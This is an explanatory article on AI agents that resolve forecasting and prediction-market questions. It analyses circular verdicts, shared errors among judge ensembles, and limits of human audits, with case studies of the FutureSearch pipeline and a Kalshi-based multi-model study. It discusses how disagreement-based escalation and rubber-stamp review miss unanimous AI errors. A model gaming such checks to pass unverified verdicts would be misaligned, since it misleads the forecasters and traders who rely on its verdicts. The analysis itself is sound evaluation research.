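# AI agents that settle questions on evidence they gathered themselves: circular verdicts, shared errors and outside checks

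## How a question is resolved, and how a resolver can end up checking itself

A forecasting question asks whether some event will happen by a given date. After that date, a resolver, which can be a person, an AI agent or a group of agents, decides whether it did. This decision is called the question's resolution. Forecasters' scores depend on it, as does money on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. People have long resolved questions at platforms such as Metaculus, which collects forecasts, and Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts. Developers now give more of this work to AI agents, which are language models that search the web, read what they find and return a verdict. Sometimes the same model, or a closely related one, has also written the question or forecast the answer, so the resolver may be checking its own work.

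### One question from start to finish

Suppose someone asks, "Will agency X publish report Y by 31 December?" The question's writer has to add resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as yes, by what date and according to which source. For example, the question might resolve yes if the final report, not a draft, is on the agency's publications page by midnight on 31 December. A verifier then looks for ambiguities and tests whether the source exists and opens. AI agents can do this job too. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the firm FutureSearch in which one agent estimates whether "an agent just like yourself" could resolve the question later.

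In October a forecaster gives a probability, say 10%. In January the resolver searches for evidence, opens the agency's page and perhaps some news reports, and returns yes or no. It can also annul the question, or declare it void, if the criteria are ambiguous or the source cannot settle it. For example, the agency may have taken the page down. On a prediction market, the resolver is part of the oracle, the mechanism that determines which outcome the market pays.

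The last step is scoring, usually with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On this question, the 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the answer is no and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it is yes.

A wrong verdict can therefore swap the scores of good and bad forecasts. Suppose the agency did publish on 30 December, but on a page that the resolver's search engine had not yet indexed. The resolver finds nothing and returns "no". The forecaster who said 10% receives 0.01 instead of 0.81, and a rival who said 90% receives 0.81 instead of 0.01.

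To find such mistakes, someone who did not make the resolutions can check a sample of them, which is called an audit. The auditor's answers serve as ground truth, the standard for scoring the resolver. In practice, ground truth always comes from another procedure, such as a careful person's judgment, an exchange's decision or a vote. A resolver with "95% accuracy" agrees with that procedure 95% of the time, so the figure is only as reliable as the procedure.

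### Closer to fact-checking than to forecasting

A forecaster estimates how likely future events are, while a resolver deals with an event whose outcome is already settled. A good forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, places resolution closer to fact verification than to forecasting. In fact verification, a system retrieves evidence for a claim and then classifies the claim as true or false. Access to the right document matters more in resolution than judgement about probabilities.

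Resolving a question is harder than ordinary fact-checking for two reasons. First, the resolver must apply the criteria literally, so the answer is still no if report Y was only leaked as a draft, or if its final version is dated 2 January. Second, a verdict of no often requires showing that something did not happen. For a very prominent event, such as Bosse and colleagues' example of a US attack on Greenland, a lack of news coverage is good evidence that it did not happen. It is much weaker evidence for an obscure bureaucratic step such as the publication of report Y.

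A resolver that finds nothing can also slip back into forecasting, reasoning that agencies are usually late, so the answer is probably no. This would often be right, since Bosse and colleagues found that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced intention within about three months almost always resolved no. But a verdict reached this way contains no information about what agency X did, and it will tend to match the forecast of anyone who relied on the same base rate.

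The main reason to automate resolution is volume. One event cannot show whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%, so comparing forecasters requires outcomes on many questions. In Bosse and colleagues' study, careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, their set of 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. Kota puts the cost of one existing AI resolver at roughly half a cent per question, whereas a disputed question on UMA, a protocol that settles bets for the market Polymarket, goes to a vote that takes 48 to 96 hours.

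Human procedures are also imperfect. According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and even professionally written questions still end in disputes. An automated resolver has to be compared with that record rather than with a perfect one.

### Four routes to circularity

A verdict is circular to the extent that its support or checks depend on the judge, the forecast or the verdict itself. In the report Y example, this can happen in four ways.

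- One model fills several roles. The model that forecast 10% in October, having found no trace of the report, resolves the question in January and overlooks the right page again.
- The evidence derives from a forecast or from an earlier verdict. The resolver finds no report but does find a market on the same event where "yes" trades at 3 cents, and takes the price as confirmation.
- The check comes from a related judge or from the same pages. A second copy of the resolver reads the same five search results and agrees.
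- Verdicts become training data for later judges or forecasters. The mistaken "no" enters a dataset, and the next forecaster learns from it that agency X misses its deadlines.

The first two already occur in working systems. In the FutureSearch study, one model, Gemini 3 Pro, both forecasts and resolves. An AI resolver from UMA, as Kota describes it, compares its answers with live Polymarket prices as a quality filter. Both choices are understandable. A developer naturally wants the strongest available model in every role, and traders may well have seen the report before the resolver did. But prices also reflect traders' guesses about how the oracle will rule, so the comparison is partly circular.

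Circularity can inflate a score, as Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They studied search engine evaluation, where language models now grade how relevant a document is to a query. They took the search systems entered in a 2024 competition and re-sorted each system's results with Umbrela, an automatic grader that runs on a language model. Human assessors judged the re-sorted results to be better. When Umbrela then graded the results it had sorted, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a standard measure of ranking quality whose maximum is 1. The same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when the human assessors' labels were used. Umbrela and the human assessors also disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

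Those numbers do not carry over directly to resolution. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, and a grader can drift far from human opinion before anyone notices. Whether Report Y is on the agency's page is a matter of fact, which limits the drift somewhat. But in resolution too, a model can be useful in one role and still give a worthless score when it takes on a second.

A verdict can become circular without anyone intending it. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic grading of reports, notes that two parts of an evaluation can become entangled by accident because they share an underlying model or merely use a similar prompt. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that when a model's judgement justifies judgements of the same kind, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor better calibration removes the fault. That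 seems right for a judge that has only another model's text to go on. It is less convincing for a resolver that has opened the agency's page and found a dated report there, because no model produced that page. The definition above therefore treats circularity as a matter of degree. The more a verdict rests on documents that exist independently of the models, the less circular it is, regardless of who delivers it.

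A human reviewer helps less if she sees the AI's verdict first. Dietz and colleagues call this the rubber-stamp effect, in which people trust a model's labels and stop looking critically. An auditor who opens only the links the resolver listed has a similar problem, because she can confirm only that report Y is absent from those pages.

### When several judges make the same mistake

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to have several judges vote. When the judges are models, or runs of one model, the group is called an ensemble. The classical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As Karge (2026) states it in *Bridging Dependence*, the theorem assumes that an odd number of voters choose independently between two options, that all are equally competent, and that each is right more often than not. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises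 with the number of voters and approaches 1.

With three judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so a panel of three judges who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. All three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases.

This result depends almost entirely on the votes being independent, and AI resolvers' votes seldom are. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists common sources of information, deliberation and strategic voting among the reasons votes correlate. Three resolvers that use the same search engine have a common source of information.

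The error correlation of two judges measures how much they tend to fail on the same questions. Each judge's results are listed as a 1 for every question it got wrong and a 0 for every question it got right, and the error correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists. Statisticians also call this the phi coefficient when the lists contain only zeros and ones, and Kohli (2026) uses that name in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. A correlation of 0 means the judges share no more mistakes than chance would produce, and a correlation of 1 means they make exactly the same ones.

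A small model shows what correlation does to a vote. Suppose that with probability c all three judges share a single draw: they rely on one misleading article, say, or one correct one, and give the same answer, which is right with probability p. Otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability

c·p + (1 − c)(p³ + 3p²(1 − p))

and all three are wrong with probability c(1 − p) + (1 − c)(1 − p)³. In this model c is also the pairwise error correlation. Two judges are both wrong with probability c(1 − p) + (1 − c)(1 − p)². Subtracting the (1 − p)² that independence would give leaves a covariance of c·p(1 − p), and dividing by each judge's variance, p(1 − p), leaves c.

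With p = 0.8 the results are as follows.

| Error correlation c | Majority right | All three wrong | Judges split 2–1 | Majority errors that come with a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.8% | 48% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 87.2% | 5.6% | 36% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 10.4% | 24% | 32% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% | none |

At c = 0.5, accuracy falls only from 89.6% to 84.8%, but the chance that all three judges are wrong rises thirteenfold. Kota measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 among three models, so 0.5 is not a pessimistic guess. Adding more judges does not help much. An independent panel of nine would be right 98.0% of the time, compared with 89.0% at c = 0.5. No number of judges can raise that above 90%, because in half of all cases they all give the same verdict, which is no more accurate than a single judge's.

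The shared draw is a deliberate simplification. In the version Karge analyses, an outside "opinion leader" forms a view and each voter independently follows it with probability π. Two votes are linked only if both voters follow the leader, so their correlation is π² when the leader is as competent as the voters. A correlation of 0.5 then requires π of about 0.71. With three judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 82.0% of the time and all three would be wrong 9.0% of the time. Both figures differ from those under the shared draw even though the pairwise correlation is the same, so a measured correlation alone does not determine how well a panel will do.

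Judges from the same model family tend to share more errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for products in online shops, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Choosing a second judge from another company is therefore worthwhile, but much of the correlation remains.

The last column of the table matters most for anyone who runs a resolver, because many systems treat disagreement as the warning sign. The FutureSearch system, for instance, calls in a fourth agent only when its first three disagree. A designer can use the same signal for escalation, which means passing a question from an automated resolver to a human one. This works very well with independent judges, since 92% of the majority's errors come with a dissenting vote. At c = 0.5 only 32% do, and checking for disagreement misses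 the other 68% because they are unanimous.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the votes alone are not enough to tell the two kinds of unanimity apart. Unanimity deserves less trust when the judges are not independent. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time when they are independent, but 86.3% of the time when c = 0.5. Kohli observed a similar drop with nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right in 90.9% of cases, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent votes.

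Circularity and correlated errors are easy to confuse, but a resolver can have either problem without the other. If one model forecasts report Y and then resolves it, the process is circular, even though there is no second judge to share its errors. Judges whose roles don't overlap can still make the same mistake. Kota describes a case in which three models from three developers had to decide whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. None of them had written the question or forecast it. All three received the same ten search results, none of which mentioned Powell, and all three answered no, although he had hosted.

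Overlapping roles and shared errors need different remedies. Giving the January verdict on report Y to a model that took no part in October removes the overlap of roles, but if the new model uses the same search engine, it will miss the report just as the old one did.

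## An AI pipeline that writes, forecasts and resolves its own questions

In the FutureSearch system, AI agents write each question, check its wording, research it, forecast the answer and resolve it. People only rate or re-resolve samples. The system therefore has both overlapping roles and shared sources of error. Bosse and colleagues published enough detail, including their prompts, to trace where either could affect the results.

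### From news articles to 1,499 questions

The pipeline started with 2,500 "seeds", texts that each gave an agent a subject. 2,000 were news articles from GDELT and Media Cloud, two projects that collect news from around the world, and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for companies in the S&P 500 stock index. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, agents turned the seeds into 14,073 draft questions about events between 15 October and 31 December. One agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough ideas per seed, and another turned each idea into a full question with definitions, dates and a source. The first agent needed web search because models without it tended to invent sources or ask about events that could no longer happen, such as a 2025 space mission that had already been postponed to 2026.

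Four verifier agents then checked each draft. One judged whether more research would improve the forecast, another looked for ambiguity, and a draft needed the top grade from both. A third opened the source and estimated whether an agent with the same tools could resolve the question later. Its answer had to be "very certainly yes", meaning a probability above 95%. The fourth made a quick forecast to catch trivial questions, but the developers found few and left them in. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts. The topics include drug approvals, court cases, hurricanes and sanctions.

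Forecasting had two stages. Between 21 and 27 October, agents searched the live web for each question and saved what they found. A model then read this research and gave a probability without searching further. Because the research was saved, Bosse and colleagues could later add Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released near the end of the year. They gave it the research GPT-5 had gathered in October and a system prompt with an October date.

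| Forecaster | Model that did the research | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

For comparison, someone who answered every question with 29%, the share that resolved yes, would score about 0.207.

### Three resolvers and a tiebreaker

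Between 15 and 22 January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. In the prompt, the developers told the agent to read the criteria literally, look for the named source instead of stopping at a search snippet, list its search queries word for word and point out the weakest step in its own argument. The verdict stood if all three agents agreed; otherwise, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

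The system resolved 436 questions yes and 1,058 no, and annulled 5. The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. The two copies with the same prompt disagreed 70 times, and each disagreed with the differently prompted agent 100 to 102 times. Changing the prompt therefore added some disagreement, but much of the total came from chance differences between runs of the same agent. When two of the three agreed, Opus sided with them 74% of the time, so it overruled the majority on only about 30 questions, or 2% of the set.

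All five annulments came from Opus. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing, and Bosse and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to accept Google snippets without checking whether the criteria allow that source. The prompt may also have contributed, because the printed version mentions annulment but lets the agent answer only true or false.

### What the human check found

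To measure the system's accuracy, FutureSearch paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions. The forecaster's verdicts differed from the system's on four. The system resolved one question "yes" that should have been "no", one "no" that should have been "yes", and two that it should have annulled.

Bosse and colleagues report an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is slightly above the observed 4% because they start by assuming that every error rate is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one error and one correct verdict to the tally, which gives (4 + 1)/(100 + 2). The interval is wide because the sample has only 100 questions. Applied to all 1,499 questions, it implies roughly 24 to 147 wrong resolutions.

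Annulment was the system's weakest point. The forecaster annulled three questions, of which the system had caught one. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one question, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. A verifier had nevertheless rated all three as almost certain to be resolvable. If 3% of the full set should be void, that is about 45 questions, nine times as many as the system annulled. Even the bottom of the reported interval for annulments, 1.1%, would mean 16 questions.

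### Proving that something did not happen

About 71% of the verdicts were "no", and a "no" often rests on a search that found nothing. How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to find the event if the event had happened. Suppose that 30% of the events in question happen, about the share in this set, and that the resolver never reports an event that did not happen. If its search finds 95% of real events, the probability that the event happened despite an empty search is

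0.30 × 0.05 / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70) = 2.1%

If the search finds only half of real events, the probability is 17.6%. Three agents would bring it down to 5.1% if each had an independent 50% chance of finding the event. But if all three type the same query into Google and read the same results, their agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 17.6%.

One question asked whether the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its main sanctions list between 15 October and 31 December, under either of two executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong. Bosse and colleagues explain that the lack of Google results about such an addition did not mean there had been none. In a notice dated 3 December, OFAC (2025) named seven Venezuelan nationals and four organisations it had listed under one of the two orders,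 so the answer was yes on the plain wording of the question.

The listings were public news, although Bosse and colleagues present this case as an example of an obscure technical matter. The U.S. Department of the Treasury issued a press release about them, *Treasury Targets Money Laundering Network Supporting Venezuelan Terrorist Organization Tren de Aragua*, and one of the people listed is a DJ and actress with millions of followers. The question was more likely difficult because no headline matched it. A resolver had to connect a story about a criminal gang with a particular executive order and then count names.

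The reliable method is to open OFAC's own record of additions for the period and count them. This also works when the answer is no, because the official list would include the event if it had happened, so its absence is strong evidence. But Bosse and colleagues found that almost all the AI agents they had used struggled with search forms, pages that load more content on a click, and long PDFs, which official records often use.

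For some questions, no complete list exists. Another question in the set asked whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing, or publish a tender, for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable. More than one body could have acted, and few newspapers would have covered it, so a careful human resolver would also have trouble with this question.

A resolver can also reach the right answer on weak evidence. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from Safe Streets and Roads for All (SS4A), a road-safety grant programme, on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December. A visitor in mid-January would see only the current version of those pages. Depending on its prompt, Opus 4.5 either concluded that nobody could verify the answer or looked up copies from that period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Gemini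 3 Pro opened the current page, saw a "last updated" date inside the window and checked nothing else.

A "yes" was probably right. The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release of 23 December, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Invests $1 Billion into Building Big, Beautiful Infrastructure* (2025), announced awards to 521 projects and linked to the list of winners. The map on the department's *All Years' SS4A Grant Awards* page is marked as last updated on the same date. That date is reasonable evidence, but it applies to the map rather than the whole page, and an editor can change a page without changing the date on it. An audit that compares only verdicts would count Gemini's shortcut as a success and Opus's more careful refusal as an error, unless the auditor also thought the question should be void.

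### Where the pipeline checks itself

The three Gemini agents agreed on 1,368 of the 1,499 questions, so no other model looked at those answers. This would hardly matter if the agents' errors were independent. They split on 8.7% of questions, which would then mean that each agent is wrong about 3% of the time and that all three are wrong together on about 0.003% of questions, or less than one question in the whole set.

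The human check makes that hard to believe. About nine of the 100 random questions should have been split ones. If all four errors had occurred on those nine, the system would have been wrong on nearly half of the questions that reached the tiebreaker. That is possible, since split questions are harder, but it seems more likely that at least one error was unanimous. Bosse and colleagues do not report whether any of the errors were unanimous, or whether all three Gemini agents missed the OFAC listings, in which case Opus would never have seen the question.

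This arrangement also gives most of the work to the model that is weaker at web research. On Deep Research Bench, FutureSearch's own test of web research, Opus 4.5 scores 0.537 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.463, both at low reasoning effort. Running Opus on a random sample of unanimous verdicts, as well as on split ones, would have given a direct estimate of how often the Gemini agents are wrong together. That estimate would probably be too low, because Opus would share some of their errors, particularly if it used the same search results.

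The questions were also chosen in a partly circular way. An agent predicted which questions agents could resolve, and the developers discarded the others before measuring how well agents resolved the rest. This is sensible for a benchmark, because a question that nobody can resolve is useless. But the accuracy of about 95% applies to questions that an agent had already picked as easy to resolve, so Metaculus or a prediction market can't infer from it how the same resolver would do on questions that people wrote without this filter. The filter is also imperfect, since the OFAC question passed it.

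The human forecaster used AI tools to help check the resolutions, but carefully verified their output. Bosse and colleagues do not name the tools or report whether the forecaster had seen the system's verdicts. If a tool missed the same press release as the Gemini agents and the forecaster did not find it some other way, the audit would have counted the resolution as correct. Such shared mistakes can only make the measured error rate too low. A person who opens the named source will catch many of them, so the check is still much more useful than a fourth Gemini agent.

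### Could shared errors explain Gemini's lead?

Gemini 3 Pro was the main resolver and also the best forecaster, scoring 0.015 better than GPT-5. If Gemini tends to misread the same situations when forecasting in October and when resolving in January, some of its wrong forecasts would match its wrong verdicts and receive good scores.

If Gemini forecasts 0.9 and the resolver wrongly records a "yes", the forecast scores 0.01 instead of 0.81. If 2% of questions had errors like this, Gemini's average score would improve by 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016, slightly more than its lead.

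Its lead over GPT-5 would change by that amount only if the same errors left GPT-5's score alone. Call Gemini's forecast p and GPT-5's forecast q. When the resolver records "yes" instead of "no", Gemini's score goes from p² to (1 − p)², a change of 1 − 2p, and GPT-5's score changes by 1 − 2q. Gemini's lead therefore grows by

(1 − 2q) − (1 − 2p) = 2(p − q)

When the resolver records "no" instead of "yes", Gemini's lead grows by 2(q − p). With either error, the lead grows by twice the amount by which Gemini's forecast was closer than GPT-5's to the wrong answer, or shrinks if GPT-5's was closer. The table shows the result when Gemini's forecast is 0.9 and the resolver wrongly records "yes".

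| GPT-5's forecast | Change in Gemini's lead on that question | Change in its average lead if 2% of questions are like this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.024 |

A mistake that both forecasters share with the resolver makes both scores look better than they should, but it does not change their order. Wrong labels on 2% of questions could produce the entire lead of 0.015 only if Gemini's forecasts on those questions were, on average, 37.5 percentage points closer to the wrong answer than the other forecaster's.

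Bosse and colleagues do not test for this, but several features of their study make an effect of that size unlikely. Their human check found two questions out of 100 with "yes" and "no" swapped, so nearly every such error would have to favour Gemini strongly. Both models also forecast from the same research, which should keep many of their forecasts close together. GPT-5 gathered that research in October, so Gemini's forecasts could not draw on the search results behind the January verdicts, even though Gemini produced the forecasts later in the year. The remaining possibility is that the same habit of interpretation, such as trusting an official announcement too much, affected both the forecasts and the verdicts.

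If the resolver favoured the whole Gemini family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash should have benefited too, yet they came last. This is weak evidence against such a bias, because they were older models and worked from different research.

This remains possible because the error rate is uncertain. If the rate is 9.8%, the top of the reported interval, and every error is a swapped label, an average lean of less than 8 percentage points would be enough to produce the lead. However, errors unrelated to the forecasts tend to hurt the better forecaster more, because its forecasts are usually closer to the true answer. In that case, Gemini's real lead could be larger than 0.015.

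Bosse and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in all of them. Resampling shows how much the ranking depends on which questions happen to be in the set, but it can't detect a bias in the labels, because every resample reuses the same labels.

A better test would have people resolve the questions on which Gemini and GPT-5 disagreed most, since under the formula above only those can change the lead much. Outsiders could do part of this work, because FutureSearch has published 1,417 of the questions with their criteria and recorded outcomes.

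### How strong is the case for the pipeline?

Bosse and colleagues argue that checking a question is much easier than writing a good one, so a system can write many and keep the best. This is convincing for questions, since outside forecasters who rated 149 of them judged only 12 (8%) to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed, though they found another 25 trivial or uninteresting. The argument is less convincing for verdicts. A "yes" is easy to check if the resolver links to a document that proves it, but most verdicts in this set were "no", and checking those can mean repeating the whole search.

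They also point out that stronger models score better. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro's score is far below the 0.207 that a constant 29% forecast would get, and labelling errors of a few per cent could not explain the gap. Labels with little connection to real events could not produce this pattern. But the pattern would look much the same if most labels were right and the few wrong ones favoured one model, so it doesn't establish that two models with close scores are ranked correctly.

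Comparisons within one model are safer, because any general tendency of the resolver to agree with that model should largely cancel out. In a further experiment on 500 questions, Bosse and colleagues had GPT-5 research and forecast several smaller questions related to each main one. Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecasts both with and without these results, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it had them.

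An estimated 3.9% of the questions need annulment, about half of Metaculus's historical 8%. This gives reason to doubt that people write clearer questions, but it doesn't prove that the AI system writes better ones. The interval around the estimate reaches 8.4%, and the comparison is between one contractor's judgement and years of decisions by Metaculus staff. A low annulment rate also doesn't show whether the resolver recognises void questions, and in the human check it missed two out of three.

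The same questions later became a benchmark called Bench to the Future 2. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* cut the set from 1,499 questions to 1,417, removing, among others, those with ambiguous criteria or a risk of incorrect resolution. On the benchmark's April 2026 leaderboard, where lower scores are better, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.130, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.141 and GPT-5.4 at 0.152. Evidently, taking most of the labels from one Gemini model does not guarantee that another will rank first.

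The next edition, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions on FutureSearch's current leaderboard. FutureSearch says the process of generating and resolving them is "automated end to end". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, republishes results from the benchmark on its *BTF-3* page. FutureSearch's leaderboard page explains in detail how the company checked whether Claude Opus 5 could have known outcomes in advance, but it reports no comparable audit of the verdicts. Some of the differences it marks as statistically significant are as small as 0.005. If 4.9% of BTF-3's yes-or-no labels were wrong, as in the earlier set, and every error were a swapped label, those errors could create a gap of that size on the yes-or-no questions. The leading forecaster's probabilities would only need to be an average of 5 percentage points closer to the wrong labels than its rival's.

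## Three models voting on the same evidence

FutureSearch took most of its verdicts from copies of one model, and a person checked only 100 of them. In a Yale thesis posted as a preprint in May 2026, Kota combined models from three developers and compared every verdict with a human one. Staff at Kalshi had already settled all 1,189 questions, and the models had neither written nor forecast them. The study has little circularity as a result, so it is well suited to measuring the effect of shared errors.

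### One packet for every model

The questions come from KalshiBench, a set of settled Kalshi markets that Nel (2025) assembled in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* to test forecasting. Nel removed contracts with ambiguous criteria, so every question has a yes or no answer. Kota kept the markets that closed in May 2025 or later, so the models were less likely to have seen the outcomes in training. Kalshi resolved 41% of these markets yes, so always answering "no" would be right 59% of the time.

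For each question, the system searched once with the search engine Exa and kept up to ten sources, none published later than a day after the market's resolution date. It gave every model the same packet of their titles, dates and extracts, so any differences in the models' answers had to come from how they read it. Each model had to answer yes or no, with no option to abstain, and give a confidence between 0 and 1 and its reasoning.

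Two of the models were DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The third was an OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 Nano in the thesis's text but as GPT-4o in its results tables.

In the voting arm of the experiment, the three models answered separately. Kota combined their answers both by simple majority and by a vote that gave more weight to confident answers. In the debate arm, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers before the vote.

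| Resolver | Questions right (of 1,189) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 966 | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model | 979 | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek | 980 | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 986 | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 992 | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 905 | 76.11% |

Kota compares these results with the 69.3% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored on KalshiBench. The comparison means little because, for KalshiBench, Nel gave the models only each question and its description and asked them to predict the outcome.

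### What correlation cost

The weighted vote beat the best single model by only 12 questions. If the three models had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time and answered roughly 100 more questions correctly. Kota measured error correlations of 0.53 between the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 between the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 between DeepSeek and Llama.

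The reported figures are enough to work out how the errors overlapped. All three models agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88.34% of those, which leaves 114 unanimous errors. They split on the other 211 questions, where the majority was right on 122 and wrong on 89. The table compares these counts with what independent errors would produce, and with the shared-draw model described earlier, in which the judges sometimes all take their answer from one source. That model uses p = 0.82, the average measured accuracy, and c = 0.6, the average measured correlation.

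| Models that were wrong | Independent errors | Shared draw, c = 0.6 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 656 | 847 | 864 |
| One | 432 | 173 | 122 |
| Two | 95 | 38 | 89 |
| All three | 7 | 131 | 114 |
| Majority right | 91.4% | 85.8% | 82.9% |

If the three models had erred independently, two of them would have outvoted a correct third on about 95 questions, close to the 89 observed. All three would have agreed on a wrong answer for about 7 questions, but they did so for 114. Nearly all the extra errors from correlation were therefore unanimous, so a count of the votes gives no warning of them.

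Every split among three judges contains two disagreeing pairs, so the pairwise disagreements determine the number of splits, whatever caused the errors. For this reason, the exact match between the shared-draw model's predicted share of split votes and the observed share, both 17.7%, is not evidence for the model.

The model does much worse on the splits themselves. In it, judges split only when they judge independently, and the majority is then right with probability

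3p²(1 − p) / (3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²) = p

or 82%. In the experiment, the majority was right on only 57.8% of split questions. The shared-draw model treats all questions as equally difficult, whereas real splits occur mostly on the hard ones.

A different statistical model allows for this by assuming two kinds of question, with votes independent within each kind. On 81% of questions each model is wrong about 4% of the time, and on the other 19% each is wrong about 80% of the time. These values reproduce all four observed counts. The match shows how voting can fail, but it isn't proof, since the values were free to fit the data. On the hard questions a majority of three would be right only about 10% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model. A majority of nine such models would be right on 81.7% of the whole set, slightly less than a majority of three.

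*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about repeated runs of one model. The runs' errors are correlated because some questions are harder than others, and adding runs moves the vote's accuracy towards the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

"Hard" here means hard for these models with these packets, and a person with a newspaper might find the same questions easy. In Kohli's experiment with nine judges, difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

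A common summary of what correlation costs is the effective number of votes. For k judges with an average error correlation of r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For Kota's panel this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4 votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also found about 1.4 effective votes among three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, when these judged which of two answers was better. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number does not predict how accurate the majority will be. For example, the two models above both have a correlation of 0.6, but one gives a majority accuracy of 85.8% and the other 82.9%.

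Kota calls the weighted vote's gain over DeepSeek significant but reports no test of it. The overlap in the models' errors allows a rough test. Llama was also wrong on 161 (77.0%) of the questions DeepSeek got wrong. All three models were wrong on 114 of those 161, so the OpenAI model alone was right on the other 47. The same subtraction for the other pairs shows that DeepSeek disagreed with both other models on 44 questions and was right on 19 and wrong on 25. A majority vote therefore gained 25 questions over DeepSeek and lost 19, a difference that chance would often produce.

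Weighting by confidence changed eight verdicts, seven of them for the better. Kota uses the exact McNemar test for other comparisons. Applied to the weighted vote and DeepSeek, it gives a p-value of about 0.07, even under the most favourable assumption about which model's dissent the changes followed. The weighted vote may well be slightly better than DeepSeek, but this experiment does not establish it.

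### Missing evidence and misread evidence

Three models can agree on a wrong answer because the packet lacks the necessary fact or because they all misread what it contains. Kota sorts the errors into types and gives an example of each, but doesn't count the errors of each type.

The question about Glen Powell and *Saturday Night Live* is the clearest case of missing evidence. The Express Tribune's *SNL announces upcoming hosts for November* (2025) reported on 17 October that he would host, and Sanwari's *When does SNL return?* (2025) reports that he did so on 15 November. The news was public for four weeks before the broadcast, but the search did not find it, and more careful reasoning about the packet would not have produced his name.

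Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. All ten sources in the packet were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered no, reasoning that a forecast does not show that the index passed that level. But the index did pass it at the start of October, according to NYSE's *Pre-Market Update + S&P 500 Closes Above 6,700 For First Time Ever* (2025). WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 10/8/2025* (2025) records a close of 6,753.72 a week later.

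Kota classes this as an error of temporal reasoning because the models treated a lack of recent reports as a sign that nothing had happened. The models did make that mistake, but the search had already failed to return a table of closing prices, which would have settled the question. Kota proposes sending such questions to a price database instead of a general search engine.

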